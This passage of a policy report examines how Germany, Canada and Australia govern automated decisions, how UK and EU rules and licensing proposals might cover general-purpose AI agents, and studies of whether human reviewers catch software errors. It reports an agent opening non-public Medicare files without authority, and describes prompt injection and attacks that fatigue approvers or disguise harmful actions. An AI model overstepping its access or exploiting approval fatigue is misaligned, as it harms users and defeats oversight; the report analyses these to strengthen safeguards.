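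But excluding discretionary decisions has two side effects. A legislature that wants to save money can change "may" to "must", which makes the decision suitable for a computer but removes the flexibility the exclusion was meant to protect. And because section 35a covers only full automation, an authority can let software draft every decision as long as an official confirms each one. How much protection this gives depends on whether the official checks the drafts.

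Excluding discretionary decisions from automation also wouldn't have caught Robodebt's error. Whether somebody was overpaid is a matter of rules and arithmetic, with little room for choice, and the error was in the facts. Section 24 of the same German Act deals with facts separately. It requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic process would have missed.

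Germany has separate provisions on automation for tax and social security, so section 35a doesn't govern two of the largest sources of routine decisions. The tax office may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, and taxpayers can create that reason by writing in a free-text box on the return. This seems a very good safeguard for the effort it takes, because the person who knows that a case is unusual can say so before the decision is made.

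Other parts of German procedure protect people less. An authority that decides automatically may skip the usual prior hearing, and may leave out its reasons where the circumstances don't call for them. Someone who doesn't know why the computer refused their application will find it harder to object.

### Canada scores each system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since 2019. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and staff management. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system if it "makes or supports" a decision, which includes systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. So a department can't avoid the rules by having an official confirm each result, as it could with section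 35a in Germany.

Before launching a system, the department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

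- **Level I**, up to 25%, means little or no impact.
- **Level II**, 26–50%, means moderate impact.
- **Level III**, 51–75%, means high impact.
- **Level IV**, 76% and above, means very high impact.

If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, its system's risk score falls by 15%. A system that scores 93 points (55%, Level III) would drop to about 79 points (47%, Level II).

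Under the 2023 text of the directive, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The deputy head, the most senior civil servant in the department, must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system. Level I needs no peer review. Levels II and III need a review by at least one qualified expert and Level IV by at least two, unless the department publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting people from the affected groups for systems at Level II and above.

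The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. Under the current instructions for the questionnaire, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a company's guide to the directive.

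The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a human overrides the system, and use these records to correct it. Such a duty would have made it harder for a department to treat the tribunal losses in Australia's Robodebt scheme as isolated cases.

Under this scoring, harmless answers about data can offset grave effects on people. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the system's impact, and the question about the type of decision carries only 8. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, but no points for anything else, would get 60 out of 169. That is 36%, or Level II, so no human would have to make the final decision, though a real system would almost certainly get points elsewhere.

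The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is suitably cautious for the questions about reducing risk but backwards for the questions about risk, because a department that knows little about its system gets a lower risk score than one that has found the problems.

The department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, so it has some reason to prefer answers that keep the system below Level III. Publication and peer review give outsiders a chance to object. But the directive isn't a statute, and Mabkhout, citing it as an example, argues that such directives guide officials but aren't truly legally binding. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores the directive, but a citizen who complains only that the department skipped the peer review may have a weaker case than one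 who can show that it broke a statute.

The directive also doesn't create the power to automate a decision. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, partly to confirm that the programme has the legal authority it needs.

### Stakes, discretion and the right to object

| | Australia | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the computer | Parliament in each statute, then the department head | A legal provision for that kind of decision | The department, with approval from its deputy head or the Treasury Board at higher levels |
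| Which decisions need a human | None under section 6A | Those with discretion or a margin of judgement, under section 35a | Those at Levels III and IV |
| How a citizen can contest the result | Internal review, then a tribunal, then the courts on points of law | An objection to the authority where available, then an administrative court | The programme's own appeal routes and judicial review |

German and Canadian rules would treat many ordinary cases differently. If an official has discretion to waive a small parking fee, section 35a prevents a computer from deciding the request alone, while Canada's questionnaire would probably put the decision at Level I, which doesn't require a human to decide. Ending someone's disability payments under fixed rules involves no discretion, so section 35a's bar would not apply, but in Canada the effect on the person could move the decision towards the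 levels at which a human must decide.

Robodebt suggests that the stakes are a better guide than discretion to which decisions need a human. Wrongly using discretion to waive a parking fee costs the state a little money, whereas a rule-bound decision can ruin someone if the facts behind it are wrong. Discretion still matters, because a program can't take account of a circumstance that nobody programmed it to check. A sensible law would require a human where the stakes are high or the decision needs a lot of judgement.

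Canada also does the most to help people use their right to object. Above the lowest level, departments must give notice that a system will make or help make the decision. At higher levels, they must also give a meaningful explanation to anyone who is refused a benefit or service. A benefits claimant who learns that the department assumed equal earnings every fortnight can see the error at once and send a payslip, while one who receives only a total has to work backwards to find the assumption.

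### A decision the secretary never made

Critics object that deeming provisions are a fiction. A statute can declare that the secretary decided to stop a pension, even though the secretary has never heard of the pensioner. On this view, the provision makes it look as if a responsible person has considered the case, when that person only approved a computer system, perhaps years earlier. If the program is wrong, the blame falls on somebody who couldn't have noticed the mistake in any individual case.

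The reply is that the law has always attributed decisions to people who didn't make them. Tax officers act in the name of deputy commissioners who never see the file, and no one thinks the taxpayer is worse off for it. Attribution gives the citizen a decision to appeal and a department to sue. It also prevents the government from arguing, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt*, that the software was responsible for itself. Without attribution, a citizen can end up like Pintarich, who couldn't rely on the tax office's letter because the court found that no official had reached a conclusion.

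The reply is right about who answers for a decision, but it doesn't address the loss of care. When a deputy commissioner delegates to a tax officer, the officer still reads the request and can notice something odd. There may be nobody to do this when a secretary delegates to a program under section 6A, and the section doesn't require the secretary to replace that check.

A better deeming provision would impose duties on the official who is treated as having made the decision. It could require the secretary, before using the program, to certify that its method is lawful and that somebody has tested it on real cases, and to publish the method and the results. The law could also settle what happens when the program makes a mistake in the citizen's favour. Australia's Migration Act already allows the minister to replace a malfunctioning program's decision, but only with one that is more favourable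 to the applicant. Under a similar rule for tax, Pintarich could have relied on an automated decision to cancel his interest, and the tax office would have borne the loss caused by its template.

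## General-purpose AI agents

Driving licences and law firms' licences each cover one kind of activity. A general-purpose AI agent is harder to classify because it can send email, use websites, make payments, accept contracts and run code to pursue whatever goal its user sets. If a tenant asked one to organise a house move, it might pay a deposit, arrange contents insurance, accept a new tenancy agreement and write to the old landlord to demand money back, all in an afternoon. In England, arranging insurance and making payments for other people can each require financial authorisation. If the landlord refused to pay, only an authorised person or firm could conduct the lawsuit for the tenant.

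Neither the UK nor the EU licenses a general-purpose agent as a whole. British regulators apply the rules they already have. Four of them, covering competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a shop's AI assistant that could concern all four. Offering credit automatically could raise data protection issues, and recommending insurance could require oversight by the Financial Conduct Authority. Searching several websites might make the assistant a regulated search service, and mishandling refunds could breach consumer law. The paper is a discussion document, not policy, but in it all four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents.

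In practice, an agent acts on its user's permission, and the law adds duties for the companies that build it, sell it or deal with it.

### Why payment rules assume a person

When someone pays online in the UK, the payment provider, often a bank, must usually carry out strong customer authentication. It checks at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that the customer must also know the amount and the payee. So when the tenant buys insurance for £180, their phone shows the insurer's name and the price, and they approve the payment with a thumbprint. This prior approval of a single payment gives the tenant a last chance to notice a mistake.

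According to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an agent can't supply a fingerprint, and the existing exemptions offer few ways round this. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, considers the check impossible when payments happen without the customer. The tenant could hand over a PIN and a phone, but the bank would learn only that somebody had the tenant's credentials, not whether the tenant had agreed to the purchase. Customers must also keep their credentials safe, so a tenant who shared them might not get a refund after a fraud.

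Solicitors Journal describes some possible routes within the current rules. The customer could authenticate once when setting up the agent, which would then use a token in place of the card details. Or the customer could list a shop as a trusted beneficiary, so that later payments to it need no further check. In both cases, the customer gives approval before the agent has chosen what to buy, and it is uncertain whether that satisfies the rules.

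People already delegate some payments, such as gas bills paid by Direct Debit. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a live test in September 2026 with the food-bank charity Trussell. An agent answered donors' questions and helped them set up a recurring gift in a chat, and donors then confirmed the payment on a GoCardless checkout page. The company calls this the UK's first live agentic payment between bank accounts. But donors knew whom they were paying and approved the payment, so the test did not cover the harder case of an agent that picks the seller and the price when its user isn't there to approve them.

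### Signed mandates with limits

With a signed mandate, the user would approve the instruction to the agent instead of the payment. The user authenticates once and signs a short digital document. The signature is a code that only the user's key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone edits the document. The tenant's mandate might allow one named agent to buy packing materials for up to £100 in total until 31 March. When the agent reaches a checkout, it presents the mandate. Before taking the money, the seller or the payment provider checks the signature, date, goods and price, and confirms that the tenant hasn't cancelled the mandate.

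Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, users authorize an agent's purchases by signing a mandate. A user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for specific items at a specific price, while a user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance.

Software can enforce a spending cap, but somebody has to keep the running total. If the cap is £100 and the agent spends £90 at each of five shops, each shop sees a purchase below the cap, but the tenant has spent £450. Only the payment provider, or another body that sees every purchase, could stop the second purchase.

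An expiry date is easy to check but may come long after the task is finished. The DRCF (2026) reports that firms that met the regulators suggested ending an agent's authority when its task is done, so that permission to find a mortgage lapses once the user has one. That is better in principle, though a bank can't easily tell whether some tasks are finished, such as whether a tenant has enough boxes. A mandate could sensibly include both an expiry date and a condition that it ends with the task.

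For each payment, Pinsent Masons suggests asking first whether the user authorised the agent at all, and then whether the purchase was within the limits. At present, providers must refund unauthorised payments unless the customer was grossly negligent or dishonest. If the tenant's agent spent £130, the payment would be outside the mandate and the provider should refund it. But £70 spent on the wrong boxes would be within the mandate, so the tenant might have no claim on the provider.

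Mandates could shift losses to customers, because an agent's mistake within the mandate's limits would count as authorised. Pinsent Masons thinks the company that deploys the agent may have to take some responsibility for whether the agent kept to its instructions. The firm also expects rules that let consumers pause, reverse or contest an agent's purchases. These rules would help most when a purchase fits the wording of the mandate but isn't what the user wanted.

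Fraud is another weak point. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a product page. The agent might then buy from a fraudster at a price within the cap, using a genuine signature. A list of approved sellers would protect the tenant better than a cap, but it would also stop the agent from buying from unknown shops, where the tenant may have wanted it to find a bargain.

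Consumers seem to share some of these doubts. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### What British regulators expect

The DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must get a human's approval, which might include the point when it needs payment details. The regulators also recognise that people who receive too many requests start to approve them automatically. Another problem is bundling, where an agent compares products, accepts the terms and pays so quickly that the user never experiences these as separate decisions. Requiring approval just before the agent accepts the terms would give the user at least one separate decision.

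Whether the company behind an agent needs a financial licence depends on what the agent does. Addleshaw Goddard thinks software that only stores card details or passes them to a seller may not need a licence, but software that initiates payments or holds money may count as a financial service. Even when a licence is needed, it may be unclear whether the platform, the operator or some other company needs it. In guidance published on 24 November 2026, the FCA warned that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice.

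The operator therefore needs a licence for only part of the agent's work. The tenant's agent might need the backing of an FCA-authorised company to arrange the insurance, but not to accept the tenancy agreement, which could commit the tenant to far more money.

The guidance also covers firms that deal with other people's agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept its payments. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI they are responsible for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that if a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can fine it, ban individuals or prosecute.

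The payment rules may soon change. A review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, found that the current rules assume a human approves each transaction, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). The government has committed to revoking the statutory rules on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible ones, as Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT consults on modernising payment services regulation* (2026) explains. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* asked how the law on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to agents. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026).

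Officials differ on how much new power this requires. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Mills told the Financial Times the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI. In October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that his priority was to make full use of the FCA's existing powers, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA is also planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

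There is less planning for agents that deal with the state. The four regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents on 16 November. The next day, Loosemore complained that, as far as he knew, nobody senior in government had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens (*Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, because a mistake in a benefits claim can be harder to undo than a bad purchase. An agent that misreports a claimant's earnings could leave them disputing a false record of their income, as Robodebt's victims had to.

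### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses of AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that a bank uses to assess people's creditworthiness would normally be high-risk, but the same agent would not be if a tenant used it to buy boxes.

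Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is running. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

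These rules require supervision but not a licence. The provider must assess the system before selling it, but for most of the listed uses it can do so without an outside body, and the deployer does not need permission to start using it. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but does not specify whether people should approve each action in advance or check it afterwards.

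The Act also treats private and business users differently. Someone who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the tenant has no duties under Article 26. But a small firm might use a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, a high-risk use that the agent's developer never intended. Article 25 can then make the firm the provider, with all the provider's duties, although the firm may know almost nothing about how the agent works.

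The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Before those dates, Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to supervise a high-risk agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues find deeper problems than the delay. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to staff who asked. When a later version ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No single sale did much harm, but the system kept making bad decisions and didn't recognise its own limits. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit such a system poorly.

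They make a similar criticism of the oversight rules, because developers design agents to work largely without humans. The criticism seems right for agents that act quickly across many services, but less so for a bank's loan decisions, since the bank can hold each decision until an employee has read the file.

Responsibility is also divided among the company that trains the model, the company that builds the agent and the organisation that uses it, and each may lack information the others have. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which could slow their response when an agent needs to be stopped. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice under those rules calls for extensive measures against misuse. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules about models can deal with risks that appear only once an agent is in use,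 or that occasional checks are enough to catch those risks.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's actions and its access to tools and data before deploying it. It also advises them to make particular people responsible for the agent, set checkpoints at which a human must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do.

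A company doesn't need permission that could be withdrawn for ignoring this advice, but it remains liable under ordinary law. The advice on access is probably the most useful part because a company can follow it without predicting every mistake. For example, denying an agent access to the payroll system prevents it from paying the wrong person.

### Credentials, certificates and a licence to transact

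Researchers have proposed schemes that come closer to a licence. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a way for any website to check whom an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. It builds on the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. An identity provider would issue a token confirming the user's identity, and a second token would identify the agent. The user would then issue a third, linking the first two and listing the agent's permissions and when they expire. The website would check that the tokens are genuine and refuse any request outside the permissions.

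Such a credential proves an agent's authority but not its skill, so a careless agent could hold a valid one. It is most useful after something goes wrong, because it links the agent to a person who can be held responsible for it. Some firms and other organisations that advised the DRCF supported similar checks, called "Know Your Agent".

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver steps in only when the agent needs consent or gets stuck, and an observer only watches but can stop the agent. Under the paper's proposal, an independent body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may work, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would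 apply with evidence that the agent behaves acceptably at that level, much like the safety case a driverless-car company gives California. Companies could check the certificate before letting the agent into their systems. A significant change to the agent would require a new evaluation.

The five levels have already reached British regulators. According to GoCardless, the Mills review has a scale with the same names, and at its top level the AI manages recurring payments within agreed limits while the customer checks in. The certificate would be hard to issue for a general-purpose agent because it has no fixed environment. An examiner could test the agent thoroughly on a few shopping sites and learn little about how it behaves on a hospital's website. If the certificate covered only the tested sites, the agent would no longer be general-purpose.

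In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell proposes licensing only agents that spend money, sign contracts or move assets. A private company, which she calls BISA after the card network Visa, would check that a real legal person stands behind each agent. Airlines and shops would have to check that an agent's licence is valid before dealing with it. If the agent booked the wrong flight, the user would pay. If the user committed fraud with it, BISA could revoke the licence, and if someone hacked it, BISA would shut it down and handle the fraud claims. A company with 100,000 agents would need a corporate licence only for those that do things like handle large transactions or negotiate with outsiders.

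This would work more like a credit card than a doctor's licence, because nobody would test whether the agent is any good. It would be a licence in the strict sense only if a state made it unlawful to transact without one. A private issuer that earned a fee per transaction, as card networks do, might be slow to revoke the licence of a customer who made many transactions. Still, Bovell's proposal gives the issuer continuing control over the agent more clearly than the credential or the certificate does.

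A general licence would not replace licences for particular professions, such as the proposed clinical licences. Lawmakers could also bar agents from such work. For example, the DRCF mentions a New York bill that would forbid chatbots from giving legal or medical advice that normally requires a licence.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files without authority on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case is a useful test of these conditions because it involved no payments, so a spending cap would have made no difference.

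A user's mandate wouldn't have helped much either. Users can only delegate authority they have, and an ordinary user has no right to open a government's private files. The EU's oversight duties probably wouldn't have applied even if they had been in force and the portal had been European, since browsing a website is not in itself a high-risk use. Prior approval might have worked, but only if the step had been flagged as needing it, and opening a private file may be hard for software to distinguish from opening a public one.

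The best-fitting condition is a scope limit on which sites the agent may visit, enforced by a system the agent can't change. If OpenAI had restricted the agent to a list of approved sites that did not include the portal, its request would have failed. Such a list is practical for an agent with a narrow job but would severely limit one whose job is to search the web.

The portal could also have refused access. Under the scheme of South and colleagues, it would have checked for a credential permitting access to those files and found none. Ordinary access controls should also block an agent without permission, however, and a portal where they fail may not check credentials properly either. An autonomy certificate would have helped only if the examiners had tested how the agent behaves when it can open files it isn't authorized to use.

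A duty to report such events would at least let others learn from them. The FCA intends to extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500, but those rules cover financial firms. A general licence could impose the same duty on every company that offers an agent.

### Objections to a general licence

The scope of a general licence is hard to define. Driving is easy to recognise, but "acting for someone" could mean anything from sorting email to selling a house. The same tool can do both, and even an email it sends can be a birthday greeting or a resignation. The DRCF uses a definition of agents broad enough to include some recommendation systems. Firms asked the regulators for duties that depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has, rather than on a simple label of agentic or not agentic.

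The best reply is to define the actions instead of the agent, as Bovell does when she exempts software that fills in forms or helps to debug code. A law could require a licence for any software that pays more than £1,000 or signs a contract lasting over a year without a human's approval. This is workable for payments and contracts but much less so for code, because a program written by an agent may cause harm only when it runs, perhaps weeks later and on somebody else's computer.

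Licensing also may not reach the agents that need it most. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a person can build an agent at home, remove its safeguards and ignore the licensing body. Supporters can answer that licenses should be checked where the action takes effect. For example, a bank could refuse payments from unlicensed agents without knowing who built them.

That answer depends on the bank recognising the agent. An agent that controls its user's own browser, with the user's passwords, can look just like the user. Strong customer authentication still hinders such an agent, which is a reason not to relax those rules before something replaces them. Email and most websites have no equivalent check, so a licence would mainly bind companies willing to apply for one. Those companies probably serve most users, and regulating them would still be worthwhile, but a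 licence would do little to stop deliberate misuse.

The cost would fall most heavily on small firms. If a certificate cost £20,000, a company with a million customers would pay 2p per customer, while a start-up with a hundred would pay £200. Small organisations already find data protection rules time-consuming, according to the DRCF. Firms also worry about depending on a handful of model providers, and an expensive licence could make that dependence worse.

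Lawmakers could reduce the burden by requiring the company that supplies an agent to hold the licence, so that a plumber who uses the agent to order parts would not need one. They could also set lighter requirements for agents that handle small sums, and let payment companies run the checks for small shops, as they already do for cards. These measures would help the plumber and the shop more than a start-up that builds an agent, which would still have to prove that its product is safe. Testing an agent that moves large sums costs about the same whether it has a hundred customers or a million.

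## Whether human review catches the errors of an automated system

Most of the licences and proposals so far rely on a human to catch some of the software's mistakes. Physicians check prescription renewals, solicitors check court papers, and tenants approve payments on their phones. If these people miss most of the errors, requiring them to check protects the public much less than it seems to.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the assumption that human review catches an algorithm's errors with the research. Green collected 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, and found three approaches to oversight. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

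Green concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. A department can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Letting reviewers override the advice often makes decisions worse, because people tend to reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overruled software recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explaining the algorithm to reviewers doesn't solve the problem, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

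Most of this evidence concerns older tools that give an official a score or a match. Newer experiments on doctors and on users of AI agents support Green on most points, but in some cases review worked fairly well.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who approves actions in advance needs time to examine each one and real power to refuse it. The reviewer lacks that power if a manager treats every refusal as a delay. Reviewing actions afterward allows more time, and the reviewer may already know how they turned out. But it is then too late to refuse them, so the reviewer needs a way to undo them, or at least to stop the software from repeating them.

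A third arrangement is live monitoring, in which a person watches the software and can step in. That person has to notice a problem, understand it and reach the stop control before harm occurs, sometimes within seconds. Germany's technical supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly and relies on the car to send an alert when it needs help.

Reviewers need a source of information besides the software. An official who checked a Robodebt notice against the same averaged income would have confirmed the false debt. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller example from a study of people using an agent that controls a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, but the agent had added only two.

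Human reviewers need enough skill to work out the right answer themselves. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to check independently. This complicates licensing because people often want to delegate tasks they find difficult.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. Each had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

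Physicians who received only sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI. The gap overstates how much worse the physicians who saw errors did than they would have done alone, because it compares them with physicians who had correct suggestions in those three cases.

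*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped a great deal when the suggested rating was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists then rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

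The harm was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment that compared participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback cut accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Answering before they saw the feedback may have protected participants somewhat, though the experiment didn't test this.

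AI advice can improve doctors' average performance even though they often fail to reject its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

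In 48 of those decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (about 65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have been readier to see support in a citation. Still, the result is worrying because developers would naturally add citations to make checking easier.

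A rise of nearly 12 points is a good result for a doctor who wants advice. But a licensing authority that relies on the doctor to stop the software's errors should care more about the 17 cases out of 48 in which the doctor didn't stop them. It should also ask whether the doctor adds anything. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. However, doctors using the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

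### People who approve an agent's actions

Most of the data on prior approval outside medicine comes from coding agents. By default, these agents used to ask permission before running a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous.

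A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar requests stop examining them.

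Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that blocks risky commands, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it let through. Adding human approval to the check would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing human approval in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people who stood to lose real files might read more carefully. But 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

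Ordinary consumers did better in a test of everyday tasks, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones.

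Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to about 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan tried standing rules as an alternative. Before the day began, another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. The rules did worse, with about 60% of the excessive actions going ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions case by case, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive requests they saw. It is unclear why they approved so many. Yan also assigned some of this group without randomisation, so the comparison is less reliable than the 40% figure.

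Many users turn approval off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In an earlier study of the same agent, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rose above 40% among experienced users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners, according to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

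Experienced users seem to be moving from approving actions in advance to monitoring them live. That may be sensible, since a person who interrupts has usually noticed something. But the interruption rate is weak evidence of how well live monitoring works, because it doesn't include the errors users missed.

Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a long run of approvals can also mislead the software's designers, because it may reflect fatigue rather than what users want. An agent that treated those approvals as a preference might stop asking for permission.

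### Checking finished work

Reviewing work afterward removes some of the time pressure, but people still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only the basics.

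Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a review was thorough.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference must be the time the repair took.

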